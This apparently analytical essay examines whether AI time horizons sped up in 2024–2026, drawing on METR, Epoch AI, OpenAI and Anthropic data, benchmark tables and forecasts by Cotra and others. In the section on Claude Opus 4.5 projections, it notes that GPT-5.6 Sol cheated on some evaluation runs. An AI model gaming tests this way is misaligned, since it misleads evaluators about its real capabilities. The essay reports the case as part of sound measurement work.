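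In December 2026, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results. They were trying to explain why OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling much faster in early 2026 while two broader measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own Capability Index, showed no matching change in trend. The Capability Index combines results from the kind of evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR's note proposes that better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their performance comes from token use and how much from the base model.

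On this account, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 could have come mainly from better use of output tokens, with base models contributing more in 2026. Capability could then rise steadily even when pre-training loss changes sharply, because both indexes let models use as many output tokens as they need. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its reports. Anthropic's data are also less clear-cut. According to Techkoll, METR observed that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that the decline seems to have sped up less than OpenAI's since then.

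Models with published weights offer a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. This gain includes the effects of everything companies do after pre-training, so longer reasoning at run time can account for only part of it. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed models that set METR's records.

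## Whether the speedup appears outside METR's tasks

If training on checkable tasks caused the speedup, it should be strong in coding and mathematics, and weak or absent in work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is an example of such work, since it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Finding a speedup outside METR's tasks requires comparing agents' recent rate of improvement with their rate before 2024, and few measures go back that far. A recent four-month doubling time in some field shows only that agents are improving quickly there, and a short time horizon shows that they are still weak.

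### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which looked for the trend outside METR's own tasks. It estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from scores that models had already achieved.

Where METR had results for single tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted its usual S-shaped curve. Many leaderboards give only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, where the odds of failure are multiplied by about 1.8 with each doubling of task length. It then found the horizon that would produce the published score.

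The human times were much rougher than those for METR's own tasks, and several came from one researcher, Thomas Kwa:

| Data | Type of work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times on practice problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own attempts at 28 questions, 24 of them correct |
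| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | The exam's three hours, divided among 15 questions by assumed difficulty |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | The average of two experts' annotations |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Using a computer by sight | The length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver takeovers, converted to time at assumed speeds |

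Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on the Mock AIME was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew the most slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether agents can operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for other skills but grew about as fast. METR put these skills about two years behind the others. That is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at one doubling every four months.

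These results make it unlikely that METR's own tasks are unusual, but they show only how fast time horizons grew recently, not whether that growth sped up. METR calculated each doubling time over the period in which the best models progressed from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest, and for most benchmarks that period is short and recent. The LiveCodeBench data, for instance, begin with Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024, only six months before o1-preview. METR described growth in every field as exponential or slightly faster, which is consistent with a speedup but doesn't demonstrate one.

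The rates may also be too high. METR thought people might tend to build benchmarks in fields where models are about to improve, which would leave out fields where progress is slower. Assuming too shallow a slope can also inflate the rate. If a model's success rate on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 90%, its horizon doubles 3.7 times under METR's usual slope, but only 1.8 times if the true slope is twice as steep. METR saw this happen on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than on its own tasks and the approximate method overstated growth.

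The study also can't compare checkable work with other work, because benchmarks are nearly always easy to score. The computer-use tests are too, so fast progress on them isn't evidence against the prediction. Driving is the only field in the study without a benchmark, but Tesla's software isn't a language model, so its slow progress is little evidence of how language models respond to reinforcement learning.

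### Two coding tests with opposite results

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling in under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. This was faster than on METR's own tasks and was the shortest doubling time in METR's early work.

The human times may account for part of the difference. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR mostly timed newcomers. Knowing the code probably saves a larger share of the time on a small repair, where most of the work is finding the right line. The estimates would then understate the length of short tasks more than that of long ones, making time horizons appear to grow faster.

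For example, suppose the frontier moves from five-minute repairs to two-hour repairs in 14 months. It has doubled 4.6 times, or once every three months. But if the five-minute repairs would take a newcomer 15 minutes and the two-hour figure is right, it has doubled only three times, or once every 4.7 months. Underestimating how long the short tasks take can therefore make an ordinary recent rate look exceptional, even if the estimates for long tasks are correct.

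SWE-bench Verified is also poorly suited to showing whether the rate changed with the first reasoning models, because the series in METR's July study leaves out both o1 and o3.

WeirdML provides evidence against a speedup. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 study, it was the only one where a single straight line best predicted later models' results. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction, because a program scores WeirdML automatically, and companies could in principle have trained on such problems as easily as on any others.

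Epoch AI offered two explanations. The first is that companies have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on WeirdML's unusually restrictive setup. If so, the speedup would appear only on the kinds of work that companies train on, not on every task that can be checked. A speedup on one coding test would then not imply a speedup on another.

The other explanation is lack of data. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's forecasts for WeirdML also began only in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out and probably after any jump had happened.

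The shortage of data could explain the WeirdML result by itself, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation.

### Work that people judge

Automated tests can also pass work that a person would reject. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software issues and scored its work with tests written by the projects' maintainers. The model passed the tests on 38% of the issues, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Because METR tested only one model, the result shows a gap between test scores and usable work, but not whether the two are improving at different rates. If models are getting better mainly at passing tests, useful work is improving more slowly than the scores.

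The largest set of human judgments comes from MIT FutureTech's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. The raters had done the job in question. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

The horizon doubled every 3.8 months on work that no program can check, a rate similar to METR's fast trend. But task length hardly affected success in these data. Each doubling of length raised the odds of failure by about 10%, compared with about 80% on METR's tasks. When success depends so little on length, a small improvement in success greatly lengthens the 50% horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to 65%, while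 the 50% horizon went from a few hours to a week. On METR's tasks, the same rise in success would have only about doubled the horizon.

In its July study, METR treated a horizon as meaningless if the slope was below 0.25 for most models. In the same units, the slope in Mertens and colleagues' data is about 0.09, and they could not distinguish it from zero in roughly three-quarters of job families. The success rates are a better guide, and they rose by a steadier 8 to 11 percentage points a year. That is compatible with a weaker speedup in this kind of work, but the trend starts in 2024, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

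### AI research inside OpenAI and Google

Naam compares agents' results on work that researchers at OpenAI and Google give them with METR horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. The extrapolation puts the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did.

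OpenAI's own account is more favourable to the agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that success rates generally rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths, although more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes and excluded those it was uncertain about, so these figures too favour tasks whose outcomes can be determined.

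OpenAI published new figures in November in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These four numbers give a rough estimate of the horizons. The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that each rate applies at the middle of its band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), with METR's kind of curve drawn through the two points. The first two rows use a separate slope for each month, and the last two use the average slope for both.

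| Slope | Reliability | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared | 50% | 37 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Shared | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

So Naam's figure of about 12 minutes is plausible, and internal horizons are much shorter than the extrapolations. His claim about slow growth is less well supported, because the same success rates can give almost no growth in the 80% horizon or a doubling every three and a half months, depending on the slope. The 80% horizons are also far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. The 50% horizon grew quickly with either slope.

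OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better models. The data also cover only seven months of 2026, so they can't show whether progress sped up in 2024.

Naam records three objections to his comparison, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another score, not measured on METR's tasks, and it describes frontier models instead of the ones the companies were using. When Naam bases the comparison on the models they were using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, about a quarter of the larger figures.

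Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A lead could explain why the frontier time horizon is longer than that of OpenAI's or Google's models, but not the gap that remains after matching the models.

The objection about impossible tasks matters most at 80% reliability. Some real requests may be impossible as stated, because the data are missing or the idea can't work. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

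The human times may not be comparable either. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, applying that ratio would turn 12 minutes into one to three and a half hours, which would close much of the gap.

Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% as failures, but they can include tasks that agents finished with some help. Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two types of work, since code is usually easier to test than a judgment about whether a training run is going wrong. Differences in task length could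 explain it.

In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it was automating some components. That finding concerns the overall pace of research, which can stay the same while agents take on longer tasks.

### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added new tasks to METR's evaluations. These tasks call for judgment, have no simple way to check the results, and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did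 worse than people.

However, models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful or the two statements cover different models.

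The low scores fit the prediction that progress should be weaker where success is hard to check, but they again show only the level of ability. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and nobody graded the 2023 models on the same tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

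## Whether the faster trend held in 2026

Models released in 2026 are a better test of the faster trend than any earlier models, because analysts had already published the claim that time horizons were doubling every three to four months. Those analysts could not have chosen their time window, break date or curve to fit the new results.

### Two projections from Claude Opus 4.5

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes using the TH1.1 tasks. If horizons double every D months, a frontier model released m months later should have a horizon of 320 × 2^(m/D) minutes. The table compares this projection with METR's estimates, in hours.

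| Model | Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 8.2 | 11.4 | about 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 10.7 | 18 | 11.3 or 270 |
| (End of the year) | December 2026 | 20 | 53 | – |

The first three models set records and were all above the four-month line. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled every 2.6 months. At the older, slower rate, it would not have reached 17 hours until mid-November. GPT-5.6 Sol's result doesn't favor either trend, because it depends on how the runs in which it cheated are scored. The model is almost on the slower line if those runs count as failures and far above both lines if they count as successes.

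The choice of starting point makes little difference. If the projection starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, the four-month line reaches 10 hours in February and 14 in April, still below the measured horizons. The 320-minute figure also predates March, when METR (2026) corrected its curve fitting and lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so both lines in the table are, if anything, too high.

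But these are estimates for single models, with large margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both projections for February. METR separately adjusted the model's estimate for noisy human times and for public tasks, and each adjustment lowered it to between seven and eight hours, between the two projections. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon would have to be half the measured value to match the slower trend, and METR often can't rule out an error of that size.

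The two highest records also both come from Anthropic, and the fast growth of early 2026 rests mostly on those two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its chart on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six and a half hours, close to the slow line. From GPT-5.2 to the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's horizon doubled only about every eight months, though this understates OpenAI's growth if GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly.

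The new results also help test Greenblatt's suggestion of a one-off jump at o3, which the 2025 data could not rule out. A line through the six record-setters from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview has a doubling time of 117 days. The 95% range, based on the scatter between models, is 91 to 162 days, which excludes a doubling time of seven months. Without Claude Mythos Preview, the range is 88 to 220 days, which just includes seven months. The case against a jump therefore depends on the Claude Mythos Preview measurement, which METR trusts least.

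### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the agent often fails as well as tasks that it often completes, and TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, agents with 12-, 24- and 48-hour horizons should complete 46%, 56% and 66% of 16-hour tasks. On five such tasks, they would average 2.3, 2.8 and 3.3 successes. The agent with a 48-hour horizon would therefore average only one more success than the agent with a 12-hour horizon, although the gap between their horizons represents eight months of progress at the fast rate. Results on shorter tasks help to fit the curve, but the horizon estimate then depends on the curve having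 the right shape.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

METR's coverage of recent models also has gaps. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September with ten business days of API access and five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning.

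### Cotra's two forecasts

Even well-informed people had little confidence in the fast trend at the start of 2026, as Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a median frontier time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She put this median slightly above the long-run trend because recent growth might have been faster.

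Reaching a horizon of 24 hours would have required a doubling about every six months from Claude Opus 4.5, and reaching 40 hours would have required one about every four and a half months. Cotra therefore gave less than a 20% chance to the 53 hours predicted by the four-month trend. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

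Cotra abandoned the forecast on 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She changed her mind because the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, though she did not take its estimated 12-hour horizon literally. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December takes a doubling every three and a half months, so her new forecast roughly continues the post-2024 growth rate from a higher starting point.

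Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning at such lengths. One person has to keep an entire hour-long debugging job in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. If most long projects divide this way, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies of it planning and others doing the work. Measured horizons could then rise sharply without any faster improvement in the underlying models. Cotra thinks dividing the work probably won't fully succeed, because planning how to split up a six-month project well may take two months.

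### METR's longer tasks

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added the TH2 tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include some estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, including tasks that require judgment. The update covers only public models.

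A doubling time fitted over several years responds slowly to growth in the last year, so a figure of 3.6 months doesn't confirm that the fast trend held in 2026. To show how slowly, the next table adds four hypothetical frontier models to METR's January data for TH1.1, one every three months from February to November 2026. Each row assumes a different pace of growth after Claude Opus 4.5. All doubling times are in months.

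| Doubling time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Fit starting in May 2024 | Fit starting in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 3.5, slowing evenly to 7 over 2026 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Even if growth had returned to the old rate immediately after Claude Opus 4.5, a fit starting in May 2024 would show a doubling time of 4.1 months. METR's figure of 3.6 months is only half a month shorter, so it counts only weakly against an early return to the old rate. It is consistent with both a lasting four-month trend and a burst of faster growth that faded during 2026. For a fit starting in March 2023, 3.6 months would mean that growth had sped up further, to a doubling about every 2.6 months.

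The change of tasks also adds uncertainty. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and TH2 changes the mix of tasks more. Errors in the human completion times are probably a smaller problem. If they matter as little with TH2 as they did in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, METR's figure would stay between 3.2 and 4.0 months.

### Whether progress sped up again at Anthropic

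Two weeks before the TH2 update, METR reported evidence of a second acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff at Anthropic had reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

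The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Earlier analyses had attributed the fast growth in the comparison period to reasoning models. For most of that period, the time horizons of Anthropic's models were already doubling about every four months. If their growth sped up by the same factor as AECI's, they would now double about every two months. The measured pace from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview was one doubling every 2.6 months, which is closer to two months than to four, but it comes from only two models.

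METR guesses that AI systems doing AI research account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic sped up then because it had begun large-scale reinforcement learning.

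A doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
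3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models boost their productivity about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate rests on a very simple model of research.

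### What Anthropic redacted, and the objections

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, but Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speedup. The redacted evidence was also open to interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

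METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens and did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but disagrees with Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

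The AECI figure depends on how METR analyses the data. Alternative choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to frontier time horizons because it covers the whole industry. It would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 2.9 months.

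It is also still hard to tell a jump from a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

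The unreleased models don't rule out a mixture of a jump and a faster slope, though. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased entries have the same dates as public models, so dprkay infers that they are versions of those models. Their scores differ from the public ones by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If the inference is right, these entries add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

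A second acceleration, even if real, would not show that the first was permanent. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI research assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without that assistance would still be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. This suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning had not faded at Anthropic by October 2026, whereas the compute argument for a temporary burst would imply an earlier fade. But the calculation depends on METR's 80% figure, the least certain number in its assessment.

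### A sharper break in pre-training loss

OpenAI's data contain a much larger break in 2026, in pre-training loss rather than capabilities. In February, the loss began falling about seven times as fast, and in the nine months since, it has fallen as far as it would have in five years at the old rate. If capabilities followed pre-training loss closely, OpenAI's models should have improved much faster in 2026.

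But neither the ECI nor METR's Capability Index shows a matching change in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that the models also differed in how well they used output tokens.

The discrepancy is also a reason for caution about the redacted evidence, because the internal data that Anthropic shared with METR included measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's case shows that a measure of training can change pace abruptly while broad measures of capability continue as before. The published estimate doesn't have this weakness, because AECI is a measure of capability.

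### Which views lost ground

The S-curve lost the most support. The simplest version by Ge and colleagues implied a ceiling of three to four and a half hours, and even the lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is above that. Their version with separate curves for base models and reasoning is harder to dismiss, because it puts the steepest growth from reasoning in June 2026, and the slowdown it predicts would have begun only recently. The TH2 results show no sign of a slowdown, but they include few models released after June.

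The single seven-month trend also fit the 2026 results poorly. Claude Mythos Preview reached in April the time horizon that the trend predicted for November, and METR's longer tasks give a doubling time about half as long. The trend can still be defended on the grounds that the highest horizons are uncertain by a factor of two and that the horizons of OpenAI's models grew more slowly. But the 2025 models were already above the trend, and the frontier moved further from it in 2026 instead of falling back towards it. This also makes a one-off jump at o3 less likely, unless there was another jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

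The 3.6-month doubling time fits a temporary burst as well as it fits a lasting four-month trend, because advocates of the burst view expected growth to slow gradually during 2026 or in 2027. AI assistance with research has made that view harder to test, since such assistance could keep growth fast after the original cause of the burst had faded.

The Anthropic assessment gave the accelerating curve some support, although METR's explanation differs from Lifland's main argument. METR found that research itself had become faster, whereas Lifland expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last even if AI contributes nothing to research.
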